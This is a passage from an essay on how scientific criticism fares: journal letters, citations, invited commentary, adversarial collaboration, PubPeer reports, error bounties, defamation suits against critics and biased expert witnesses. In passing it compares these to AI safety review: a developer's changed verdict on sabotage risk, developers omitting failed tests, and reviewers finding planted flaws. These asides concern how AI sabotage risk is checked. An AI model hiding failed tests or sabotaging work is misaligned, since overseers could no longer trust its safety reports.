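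The editors of the *New England Journal* gave two reasons. They said the journal had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and lacked the space to report every outcome. Yet the trial reports in the sample added an average of 5.4 unregistered outcomes without declaring them as new. The journal also gave reporters a list of six supposed errors in one of the letters. Goldacre and colleagues say the journal was wrong on all six, and that in one case its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. This is one side's account, but the team put its data and the correspondence online, so readers can check it.

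Editors at *Annals* posted a warning under four of the five letters, telling readers not to treat the project's assessments as an accurate reflection of a trial's quality and saying that the comments did not merit a response. After that, no *Annals* author addressed the point about outcomes. The journal later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication alongside their trials, but it told journalists that it had planned the change before the critics complained. Outsiders can't tell what role the letters played, just as they can't tell what role criticism played in Anthropic's changed verdict on sabotage.

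When journals published the letters, authors usually replied. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 research teams to the 23 published letters, including a reply to every letter in *The Lancet*. Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some authors wrote that it was enough to settle the outcomes before looking at the data, although under the guidelines, authors should declare any change made after the trial starts. Others stressed how hard trials are to run, or argued that the discrepancies did not affect the main result. This last defence is the most reasonable and could be true of a particular trial, but it did not justify leaving the discrepancy undeclared. *The Lancet*'s editors gave no view when asked directly whether they thought the outcomes had been correctly reported.

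| Sample | Criticisms | No published reply from the authors | Reply from the authors | Formal corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in 22 fields, articles from 2018 | 58 | 14 (24%) | 44 (76%) | 2 |
| *BMJ*, 2005–2007 | 105 | 58 (55%) | 47 (45%) | not counted |
| Five medical journals, late 2015 | 58 | 38 (66%) | 20 (34%) | 2 |

In the last row, 35 of the 38 unanswered letters went unanswered because the journals never published them. Under the theory of hidden evidence, critics with only public documents should mainly win corrected details (grade 3). These critics had public documents, an objective standard and a very low error rate, and they won a correction to a trial report once in 58 attempts. Inviting a reply seems to be much better at producing replies than changes.

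### Whether other scientists notice

Criticism might still work by influencing readers. Readers who see a convincing critique should rely less on the original paper, even if its authors never concede. Researchers usually test this by counting citations.

Chen and colleagues matched each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal and field, of similar age and with a similar number of citations by the date of the letter. Over the next three years, the two groups gained citations at about the same rate in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*. In the remaining physics journals, the criticised papers gained very slightly more. A similar comparison of the lead authors' careers found no effect on how much they published or how often others cited their later work. Ignoring a critique therefore seems to do an author no measurable harm, which may help explain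 why so many authors don't respond.

The most likely explanation is that few people see the letters. Only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticised article from the three general journals also cited the critique. For the physics journals, the share was about 15%, and both shares fell over time. Papers that cited both tended to be closer in subject to the original article, so specialists probably know about the dispute while readers in more distant fields don't. However, Chen and colleagues could not observe who had read the letters, and some scientists may have read one but not cited it because they found it weak.

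In an older study of fisheries science, Jeannette Banobi and colleagues (2011) read citations as well as counting them, and their results were similarly gloomy. They followed seven prominent papers that had attracted rebuttals. Other papers cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) reports that only 5% of the citations of the originals were critical, and that citations did not fall after the rebuttals came out. Some authors cited a rebuttal as if it supported the paper it criticised. Rebuttals fared better in less prestigious journals, which had more specialist readers and ran rebuttals averaging about seven pages, while *Nature* and *Science* allowed fewer than two.

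Citations are an imprecise measure, however, as one of the seven disputes shows. In 2006 the marine biologist Boris Worm and colleagues published a paper in *Science* on the loss of ocean species, which included a projection that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. The projection drew headlines and about ten rebuttals. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, read 664 papers that cited the article and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. Most scientists were citing it for something else, so a successful rebuttal of the projection would have given them no reason to stop.

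Failed replications, in which another team repeats a study and gets a different result, seem to do somewhat more damage. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers before and after a published failure. They estimated that the failure was associated with a 14% drop in yearly citations, from about 24 to 21, and that the gap widened with time. Four earlier studies had used smaller samples and given mixed results. In one of them, papers that failed to replicate were still cited more than papers that replicated, and only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure.

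Chen and colleagues' results count against the idea that new data persuade where arguments do not. Many of the critical letters they studied also contained replications or new data, and *PNAS*, whose letters did so least often, showed the same lack of effect as *Nature* and *Science*. The replication failures in psychology also came during a well-publicised crisis, and many came from large projects that the whole field was watching. Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers without a failed replication, so other criticism of the same research may account for part of the decline in citations. Even if the failed replications caused the whole decline, citations fell by only a seventh.

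### Invited commentary

Some journals don't wait for critics to write in. Sol Tax, who founded *Current Anthropology* in 1959, began sending articles to other specialists and printing their comments beside the text, followed by a reply from the author. The psychologist Stevan Harnad took this as the model for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which he launched in 1978. The procedure there runs as follows:

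1. An author submits a long "target article", and editors and referees review it as they would at any other journal.
2. Once the journal has accepted the article, it circulates the text and invites proposals for commentaries. People who want to write one explain their expertise and which part of the argument they would discuss.
3. The editors choose a set of commentators from different fields and with different views. Each writes up to about 1,000 words.
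4. The author reads all the commentaries and writes a single response.
5. The journal publishes the article, the commentaries and the response together.

This removes several obstacles that letter-writers face. Commentators know that their piece has a good chance of appearing and will count as a publication in a well-known journal, so they have both a better chance of being heard and a greater reward. A target article often draws two dozen commentaries, whereas only about one article in fifty in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample drew any critique. The comparison overstates the format's advantage, because its editors choose articles that people want to argue about. It still supports the prediction that asking named critics works better than waiting for unsolicited critiques.

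It is unclear whether target authors in these journals concede more, because there seems to be no count of how often they withdraw or revise a conclusion. The format gives them little occasion to do so, since the article is final before the commentaries arrive and any change of mind has to appear in the response. An author facing 25 critics can also group them by theme, answer the weaker version of each objection, and point out that some of them contradict one another. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the "Chinese room" argument in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, claiming that running a computer program could never be enough for understanding. The journal printed it with 27 commentaries, many of them hostile. Searle answered them and kept his conclusion (grade 2). Yet the commentaries set out most of the main objections that philosophers still discuss, so a student learns far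 more from reading them with the article than from reading the article alone.

### Adversarial collaboration

In the strongest version of the idea, opponents work together, which is how the dispute over fisheries ended. Worm and Ray Hilborn, one of the fiercest critics of the 2048 projection, met for a radio discussion, found they agreed on more than they had expected, and assembled a joint research group with other scientists from both camps. The group pooled its data, which the separate critics had not been able to do. In their 2009 paper, the researchers dropped the forecast of general collapse and expected fish stocks to rebuild in five of the ten ecosystems they had studied closely, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's account of Banobi's paper. This was a grade 5 response by an author who had already faced a series of rebuttals.

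The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed a more formal version called "adversarial collaboration". Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman set out rules for it in 2001. The two sides choose a neutral arbiter and agree on a test before anyone sees the results. Each side also writes down what it expects to find and how it would interpret a result that went against it, which makes it harder for the losing side to claim afterwards that the test was unfair.

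Kahneman later went through the process over one of his own findings. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using many more reports, collected by smartphone, found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Cheerful people could too easily get the top score on the 2010 study's questions, so it had really measured unhappiness. Kahneman accepted that the original conclusion was too broad, and Killingsworth accepted that he had missed the exception.

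The largest test so far, and a less clear-cut one, is the Cogitate Consortium's comparison of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in April 2025. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory places consciousness in tightly connected networks, mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading defender is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex at the front playing a central part. Supporters of each theory had published many experiments in its favour, usually without testing the other.

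Advocates of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the design, the conflicting predictions and how to interpret each possible result, and registered them in advance. Laboratories belonging to neither camp then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, such as faces and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain will stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image is visible, while workspace theory predicts a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it vanishes.

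Each theory got something right and something important wrong. Activity in some areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the sustained synchronisation didn't appear. The researchers could read some information about the image from frontal areas, as the workspace theory requires, but not other details, and the second burst was generally absent. The paper, whose authors included advocates of both theories, concluded that the results substantially challenged key tenets of both.

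None of the advocates gave up their theory. Those on each side suggested that limits of the experiment might explain the failed prediction, much as authors do in ordinary replies to letters. This is grade 4 on the outcome scale, because each side kept its conclusion even though the evidence it has to account for changed. The concession is still worth more than most, because both sides had written beforehand that these results would count against them, and readers can compare later excuses with that record.

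These examples don't show that the format causes people to concede. Researchers who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open to changing their minds than those who refuse, and failed collaborations may never be published. The format is also slow. The consciousness project took more than five years from planning to publication, although the study of income needed no new data and took much less time. In all the successful cases, both sides could examine the same evidence, which letter-writers rarely can.

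### The journal as publisher of claim and critique

The editor who decides whether to print a critique usually works for the journal that accepted the article, and a serious error in the article reflects badly on both. Hardwicke called this an inherent conflict of interest in Times Higher Education's *World's top journals 'limiting critiques'* (2022), and proposed that journals appoint an independent editor to handle critiques, corrections and retractions. The best evidence that the conflict matters comes from COMPare, whose researchers kept copies of the letters that journals rejected. Normally nobody outside the journal knows how many critiques it rejects or how good they are. Hardwicke and colleagues therefore also want journals to publish the number of critiques they receive, reject and print, which would take very little effort.

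Editors have honest reasons to be selective. Many critiques are wrong, and checking them takes time that authors and reviewers would rather spend on research. AI is making this problem worse. *Letter Mills* (Maier, 2026) describes a critic who makes an assumption about a detail that a paper leaves unstated, then has an AI system work out the consequences. The mathematics can be correct even when the objection has nothing to do with what the researchers did. The critic may gain a publication in a famous journal, while the authors have to find the mistake. The effort of writing a critique used to filter out some of the bad ones, and a journal that now removes every limit could receive more critiques than anyone can answer.

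One compromise, used by the *BMJ*, is to publish criticism at two levels. The journal posts comments online quickly with light moderation, then turns the most useful ones into formal letters that enter the permanent record and earn their authors some credit. Readers see criticism early, and the journal doesn't have to treat every comment as equal to a reviewed article. The conflict of interest remains, since the same editors choose which comments to promote, but they can no longer hide an objection from readers by rejecting it.

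A more basic defence of commentary is that it exists to inform readers, not to convert the author. Schriger and Altman call critique after publication the "final arbiter" of what a paper means. On this view, it hardly matters that authors stood firm in 41 of 44 replies. Authors have reputations to protect and may be the people least likely to judge an objection fairly. A doctor deciding whether to use a treatment can weigh the letter and the reply without waiting for their writers to agree.

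The argument holds only if readers find the critique. Half of the 58 critiques in Hardwicke and colleagues' sample were behind a paywall, and for seven of those the criticised article was free. On the *Annals* website, readers needed an account to see a comment identifying misreporting in a trial whose abstract was open to everyone. The case that invited commentary serves readers is much stronger, because the objections appear in the same issue as the article.

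However, people may not write criticism even where it would be widely seen. PubMed Commons let researchers comment on entries in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, where almost everyone in the field would come across the comments. It closed in 2018 because too few people used it.

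## Public error reports and the people who file them

PubPeer, a rival website launched in 2012, held about 54,000 comments when PubMed Commons closed, according to Jefferson and Doshi's *RIP PubMed commons* (2018). PubMed Commons had collected 7,629 comments from 1,551 people, by Farabough's (2021) count. On both sites, critics could publish without a journal editor's approval, unlike people who write letters to a journal. PubPeer's archive is large enough for researchers to count how journals respond to public error reports.

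### Anonymous comments and signed ones

People comment on PubPeer under their own names or under pseudonyms that the site assigns. PubPeer then emails the paper's authors, who can reply and upload their original data or images (Indiana University, 2022). Moderators enforce the site's rules, and the journal has no say. PubPeer allows only facts, logic and information that readers can verify. A commenter may write that two images look identical, but not that the authors committed fraud. A laboratory member who watched a colleague invent data can't report it there, because readers can't check what that person saw.

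Science Integrity Digest's *PubPeer a website to comment on scientific papers* (2019) reports that PubPeer fought off a subpoena that threatened its commenters' anonymity, then stopped recording their internet addresses so that it would have none to hand over in future.

PubMed Commons accepted only signed comments, as *PubMed Commons closure* notes. A junior researcher who criticised a senior one there might later meet that person as a reviewer or on a hiring committee. This risk probably explains much of the difference in use between PubMed Commons and PubPeer, but the sites also differed in other ways. PubMed Commons restricted commenting to verified users, and bots wrote some of PubPeer's comments (13% of the posts in one large sample).

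### What journals do about a flag

That sample comes from *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, for which Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) collected PubPeer comments up to January 2020. They removed the robots' posts and used keywords to sort 17,244 papers by the kind of comment each had received. When they checked 4,000 comments by hand, the sorting was right 88% of the time. They then checked whether the journal had issued a correction, a retraction or an "expression of concern", which warns readers about a possible problem.

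| What the comments were about | Papers | Share with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism, fake peer review and similar fraud | 1,698 | 29.4% |
| Honest errors | 408 | 21.1% |
| Manipulated images or data | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Flawed methods | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| Missing information | 284 | 8.1% |
| Disagreement over methods or interpretation | 2,539 | 4.3% |
| Praise | 131 | 1.5% |

Journals had issued a notice for 21.5% of papers across the four kinds of error and misconduct at the top of the table, but for only 4.3% where the comment was a disagreement. Journal letters, which also mostly concern interpretation, had a similar record, with 58 critiques leading to two corrections. PubPeer's better overall record is therefore probably due more to the kind of fault people report there than to the site itself.

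Corrections came about 10 months after the first comment and retractions about 18 months after. Journals had less time to act on recent papers, so Ortega and Delgado-Quirós extended the trend from older ones and estimated that 34% of the flagged papers from 2019 would eventually get a notice. This is only a linear projection, but newer counts give similar figures.

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. The team became suspicious because hundreds of drugs seemed to work in animals, although none works in patients. They inspected images from a random sample of 80 studies by eye, ran image-checking software on all 608, and found 243 papers with serious problems, nearly all of them images reused for different experiments. They reported the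 problems to the journals and, under a real name, on PubPeer. By July 2025 journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers (23%) and retracted 19 (8%), but nine of the corrected papers still contained faulty images. Some of the reports were recent, so the shares corrected and retracted should rise.

Clinical journals have been slower to act on error reports. Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote privately to editors and publishers about 891 papers with signs of untrustworthy data, and described the responses in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (2025). By April 2024 the journals had reached a decision on 30% of the papers, and the estimated median wait was 38 months. These delays can harm patients. Guideline writers changed their advice on a device used in caesarean sections only after a journal retracted the main trial, five years after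 critics first raised concerns.

Journals can do much better when they want to. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and four colleagues worked with the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and reported in 2018 that 59 of 960 papers contained duplicated images. The journal corrected 41 of these, retracted 5 and took no action on 13. Most of the duplications seem to have been mistakes in assembling a figure, for which a correction is the right response. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite the study's low retraction rate as a sign of weak enforcement, but counting only retractions makes journals look worse than they are.

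Retractions also depend heavily on the publisher. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that Elsevier had retracted about 4 of every 10,000 publications and Hindawi 320. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", had retracted 354 works, nearly all because of a single incident. Publishers differ even when the same critics send them similar complaints. In Shivantha and colleagues' sample, Taylor & Francis retracted or issued a warning about nearly every paper it reached a decision on, while Wiley did so for about two-thirds. Some of this variation may come from differences between the papers, but a critic's success depends partly on which publisher receives the complaint.

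### What readers can see and what only the authors have

Readers can see overlapping images, copied text and impossible statistics in the published paper. Anyone can compare the overlapping images side by side, and the author can't dismiss the overlap as a matter of interpretation. But readers can't determine which image is correct, or whether the author made a mistake or cheated, without the original files.

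Journal editors can ask authors to correct errors before publication. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes how the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) began using software to screen the images in manuscripts it had accepted but not yet published. In the first month, the software found duplications in 16 manuscripts at one journal. Most authors fixed the figure or added an attribution. The editors told one group to repeat an entire experiment, and they withdrew another paper's acceptance because the authors' explanation was inadequate.

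Shivantha and colleagues obtained 152 retractions (grade 5) without special access, although in theory critics limited to public documents should mainly win corrected details (grade 3). Public evidence can be enough for a retraction when it leads an editor to demand the private data and count a failure to answer against the author, which in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever holds the data.

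Many faults leave no visible sign. A careful forger can invent plausible numbers, and a researcher can present two photographs of the same tissue as coming from different animals without anyone noticing, if the photographs don't overlap. Commenters can complain that raw data are missing, but journals issued a notice for only 8% of papers that drew complaints about missing information. Safety documents have the same problem, since outsiders can't see which failed tests a developer left out.

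### Whether publicity makes a difference

Journals might have corrected these papers without public comment. The best evidence that publicity matters comes from an anonymous blog about suspicious data, which the biologist Paul Brookes started in July 2012 and took down six months later after legal threats. By then he had discussed 274 papers on the blog and had another 223 with similar problems waiting to be posted. Journals had received reports about all of them.

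Brookes (2014) compared the two groups in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*. Journals had corrected or retracted about 23% of the papers he had discussed publicly and 3% of the others, according to counts in Times Higher Education's *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’*. Because the closure cut the list short, Brookes didn't choose which cases to keep private the way most critics do. He may still have posted the most striking ones first, which would exaggerate the effect, but a sevenfold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

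Retractions of famous papers seem to depend especially on public critics. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop looked at 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She expected 10–20% to have a PubPeer comment from before the retraction, but 58% did. Most flagged papers are never retracted, though, and the comments didn't necessarily cause these retractions, because someone may have reported the same fault to the journal separately.

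A small group files many of these reports. The ten most active commenters whom Bishop could identify made the first comment on 27% of the retracted papers. If those ten stopped, science might lose a good part of its ability to correct well-known papers, so it matters why they continue or give up.

### Paying people to find errors

Most commenters earn nothing. The psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues set up a programme at the University of Bern to change this. It is called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) and copies the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who find flaws in their code. It works as follows:

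1. The organisers choose a highly cited paper, starting with the social and behavioural sciences, and ask its authors to take part.
2. Authors who agree receive 250 Swiss francs for preparing files and answering questions.
3. A specialist checks the paper, including any data and code, for a base fee of up to 1,000 francs (about $1,100).
4. The specialist earns a bonus for any errors. It rises with their seriousness, to a maximum of 2,500 francs.
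5. The authors receive another 250 francs if the specialist finds no errors or only minor ones.

Elson set out the main rates in a *Nature* article quoted in Slashdot's *Pay Researchers To Spot Errors in Published Papers*. The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* (2024) describes the bonuses for reviewers and authors. Reviewers are paid the base fee even if they find nothing, which weakens the temptation to invent a problem. The authors' bonus is too small to sway anyone who fears a retraction, but it signals that the organisers are not simply looking for people to blame.

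In one early case, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack checked a paper by Jan Wessel, another neuroscientist, and both men then talked about it in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Reviewer and author rarely end up on such good terms after a public accusation. The programme has yet to show that it is worth its cost. Two years after the launch, the announcement of a 2026 talk, University of Zurich's *ERЯOR*, still listed comparing the benefits and costs of paid error detection as an aim, along with estimating how common each kind of error is.

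The programme's main weakness as a check is that it needs authors' consent. Authors who know of a serious fault in their paper can decline, so the papers that ERROR examines are probably better than average. The organisers could reduce this problem by publishing refusals, since readers might then take a refusal as a sign of a serious fault. But some honest authors would refuse because they are busy, and readers would suspect them unfairly.

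The fees are also modest for difficult work. A dispute over fabricated data can take hundreds of hours, and 2,500 francs spread over 200 hours comes to 12.50 francs an hour.

### What critics can lose

Three professors, Leif Nelson, Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn, write Data Colada, a blog about evidence in behavioural science. In 2021 they told Harvard University that they had found signs of altered data in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor at its business school. Harvard investigated for a year and a half, concluded that the professors were right, put Gino on unpaid leave and asked the journals for retractions. The three published their analysis only after Harvard had taken these steps. Gino denied the allegations, and in August 2023 she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million.

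Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2024) explain their defence in *Our (First?) Day In Court*. Defamation requires a false statement of fact. The data and analysis they had published were facts, and they argued that their inference that someone had changed the data was an opinion. In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed all the claims against them (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He treated their accusations as an interpretation of the available facts, and cited an earlier ruling that science, not litigation, must settle scientific controversies, according to Slashdot's *Court Clears Researchers of Defamation For Identifying Manipulated Data*. PubPeer's ban on accusations of fraud therefore protects its commenters as well as the people they criticise.

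The Data Colada bloggers won, but their defence was expensive. Data Colada's *Thank You* says more than 2,600 people donated, and Poets&Quants' *These B School Professors Have Raised More Than 300K To Defend Themselves* (2023) puts the total above $300,000. Their three universities also agreed at the start to support them. In 2025 the judge refused to make Gino pay their legal costs. Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025) reported that he had found her defamation claims weak but saw no proof that she had sued in bad faith.

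If a critic had to pay $300,000 to defend a lawsuit, a 1% chance of being sued would have an expected cost of $3,000, enough to cancel out ERROR's largest bonus. ERROR's own reviewers face much less risk because the authors have agreed to the check.

Gino's case against Harvard continued, and the university revoked her tenure in May 2025. In November 2026 Judge Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims without a trial, finding that it had substantial evidence for its decision at the time. Chavez (2026) notes in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that the judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. Later that month Gino asked the judge to reconsider her breach of contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that Harvard's defamation counterclaim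 and its request for sanctions are also pending. The counterclaim alleges that she gave the university a falsified data file to clear her name, and the sanctions request alleges that she destroyed evidence. Simonsohn, one of the bloggers, continued to write about the case. His *Metadata Falsificada* (2026) discusses the disputed file using documents that both sides filed in court.

In October 2022 Solal Pirelli, a software engineer in Switzerland, told the ACM about conference volumes that cited one computer scientist suspiciously often. When he heard nothing, he published his findings on his blog, and the scientist filed a complaint against him. A court convicted Pirelli of defamation in June 2025. Four months later the ACM told him it had found clear and convincing evidence of repeated violations, and it retracted 38 papers. An appeals court then overturned the conviction and ordered the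 scientist to pay about 27,000 francs in costs, according to Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs*. The appeals court relied heavily on the ACM's findings. Slow investigations hurt critics as well as readers, because a critic may have to defend a claim in court before the institution has confirmed it.

Companies also sue critics. In 2023, the maker of the sweetener Splenda sued the scientist Susan Schiffman over her public remarks about its safety. A judge later dismissed the case, as Retraction Watch reports in *Judge dismisses Splenda lawsuit, says courts wrong place for research debate*. Schiffman's study is under investigation by its publisher, so protection for critics will sometimes cover people who turn out to be wrong. A rule that protected only correct criticism would do little for someone deciding whether to speak, who can't be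 sure of being right.

There seems to be no survey of how often critics suffer retaliation or give up from exhaustion. We can't estimate the risk to an ordinary commenter from the known cases, because lawsuits make the news and critics who quietly delete a post after a lawyer's letter don't. Three established professors with a popular blog could also raise money more easily than most critics.

### Trivial and malicious complaints

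Public comments can also burden the people whose work they criticize. Caron, Lye and colleagues (2024) argue in *The PubPeer conundrum* that PubPeer comments have set off many misconduct proceedings under American rules that weren't designed to handle such comments. The biologist Daniel Bolnick, quoted in the blog post *A cloud hangs over the paper in question*, warns that a stream of minor complaints against one author can amount to harassment. Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR* discusses a similar worry about bounties, that people will look for errors to make money rather than to improve science.

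Some comments are trivial. Statcheck, a program that looks for inconsistent statistics, automatically posted reports on thousands of psychology papers, including ones in which it had found nothing wrong. Estimates of how many human comments deserve action depend on who judges them. An early study by Elizabeth Wager and a colleague concluded that journals needed to act on only 9 of the papers in its sample (7%). Ortega and Delgado-Quirós looked at the same classification and put the number at 31, because they thought methodological problems and honest errors also required a response.

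The available data on accuracy are more favourable to the critics:

- Bishop read 345 comments on papers from British universities and found that all of them kept to PubPeer's rules. This shows that the comments were civil and checkable, but some could still have been mistaken.
- Aquarius and colleagues began with 250 suspicious papers and dropped 7 (3%) after hearing from authors or editors or looking again. The critics made most of these judgements themselves.
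- Journals that reached a decision on Shivantha and colleagues' complaints retracted the paper or published a warning in 86% of cases, and found no need for action in 11%. This is the strongest evidence, because editors have reasons to protect their own papers. The 628 undecided cases might turn out differently.

The last two figures come from expert teams who followed a checklist or used specialised software, and who dealt openly with journals. The figures don't measure how accurate a typical anonymous comment is, and there seems to be no study that compares anonymous comments with signed ones. Still, a commenter's motive matters less when readers can check the claim, as they can when a jealous rival points out that two images are identical.

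Motive can still affect which papers a critic checks. Someone could check every paper by one enemy and report only real errors, yet leave readers with the false impression that this author is unusually careless. Checking a whole field, as Aquarius and colleagues did, avoids that unfairness.

### The papers nobody has flagged

Correction rates for flagged papers leave out the faulty papers that nobody has reported. Researchers have searched whole sets of papers to estimate how common these are, with very different results. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, inspected 20,621 papers by eye and found problematic images in 3.8%. ASM's software and staff found some image concern in 16% of accepted manuscripts, and Aquarius and colleagues found serious problems in 40% of one small field. The methods and standards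 differ too much to combine these figures into a single estimate, and all three figures cover only faults that are visible on the page.

Flagged papers are also a poor guide to where errors are most common. About 79% of the papers with reported errors in Ortega and Delgado-Quirós's sample came from the top quarter of journals, which publish about 44% of all papers. Those journals may attract more fraud, or they may have more readers looking for it.

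Problematic papers that nobody reports could matter more than slow editors. In the field that Aquarius and colleagues examined, other people had already identified only 12 of the 243 problematic papers, or 5%. If journals had acted on about one in five of those, the average rate for PubPeer reports, they would have dealt with 1% of the problematic papers. Even if journals had acted on all 12, the other 95% would have remained unaddressed until someone checked the whole field.

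## Experiments on opposing expert witnesses

In court, each side can pay an expert to look for mistakes in the other side's evidence, whereas journals and comment sites depend on critics who volunteer. Psychologists can study court cases experimentally by assigning experts to sides at random and giving them all the same files. These studies test whether working for one side changes what an expert concludes, and whether people without scientific training learn anything from two experts who disagree.

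### How courts hear and screen experts

In an American civil case, each side's expert normally writes a report, which the two sides exchange before the trial. At the trial, each expert first answers friendly questions from the lawyer who hired them, then hostile questions from the opposing lawyer in cross-examination. A judge or jury then decides whom to believe.

The judge must first decide whether the jury may hear the expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for checking that the science is sound. Its criteria include whether a theory can be tested, how often a method gives wrong results, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted the work. If a judge admitted unsound science, the Court expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit its effect.

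Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets out the screening test. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the test, which includes applying reliable methods reliably to the facts of the case. Shin's theory supports placing this burden on the party offering the evidence when that party is also the better informed.

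Screening works only if judges can recognise bad science. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of research on this in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one experiment, judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify about her own study in a sexual harassment case. Some versions of the study had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, but judges were as willing to admit these as the sound one. Lawyers who read the same material did no better, and 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, whatever its quality. In a 2001 study by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only about 5% of 400 state judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea behind the first *Daubert* criterion.

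### Hiring experts for one side

The best-known experiment on the experts themselves is by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. Earlier, the same team had compared opposing experts in 23 Texas trials of sex offenders and found that prosecution experts gave higher risk scores. But lawyers might simply have picked experts who already agreed with them. To rule this out, the team staged a consultation:

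1. The researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two risk-assessment instruments. In return, the experts agreed to score case files for what they believed was a state agency, for $400.
2. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back a few weeks later to do the scoring.
3. Each expert spent about 15 minutes with a real lawyer, who claimed to work for the prosecution or the defence. Chance decided which.
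4. The lawyer made mildly partisan remarks. As a prosecutor, he described the offenders as "a select group" who were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender posed a high risk. In both roles he hinted at future work.
5. The experts then scored up to four files, which were the same for everyone.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that only four of the 108 saw through the deception. The researchers discarded their data.

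The first instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has a maximum of 40 points and requires judgements about character, such as whether a person is glib or superficially charming. The second, the Static-99R, has a maximum of 12 points and relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the effect size for each. An effect size, *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* also determines the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert will score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert, which would be 50% without bias.

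| Instrument | Gap between the sides (*d*) | Chance that the prosecution expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R, three main files | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |

The average gap between the two sides' PCL-R scores was about three points. On the Static-99R, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013). The fourth file described an offender with very few psychopathic traits, so the defence experts had little room to give a lower PCL-R score.

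The subjective scale probably moved more because a thick file can support more than one view of someone's charm, and an expert who has just heard a lawyer's theory may notice the passages that fit it. A list of convictions gives the expert less to choose from. But experts can also disagree about how to present a number. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators in which those who usually worked for the defence preferred to report a score in ways that conveyed the lowest risk. Similarly, Heron's developer and an outside critic could agree that reviewers had found 190 of 200 hidden flaws and still disagree about whether the risk was "very low".

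One widely quoted figure makes the bias look larger than it was. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. That benchmark assumes that experts agree as closely as they do in research settings, but these experts agreed much less. On one file, the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34. An average gap of three points and a *d* of 0.7 imply a typical spread of about 4.3 points on each side. Two unbiased experts with that much spread would differ by more than six points in the prosecution's favour about 16% of the time. By this rough calculation, ordinary disagreement accounts for a little over half of the large gaps, and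 the lawyer's talk accounts for the others.

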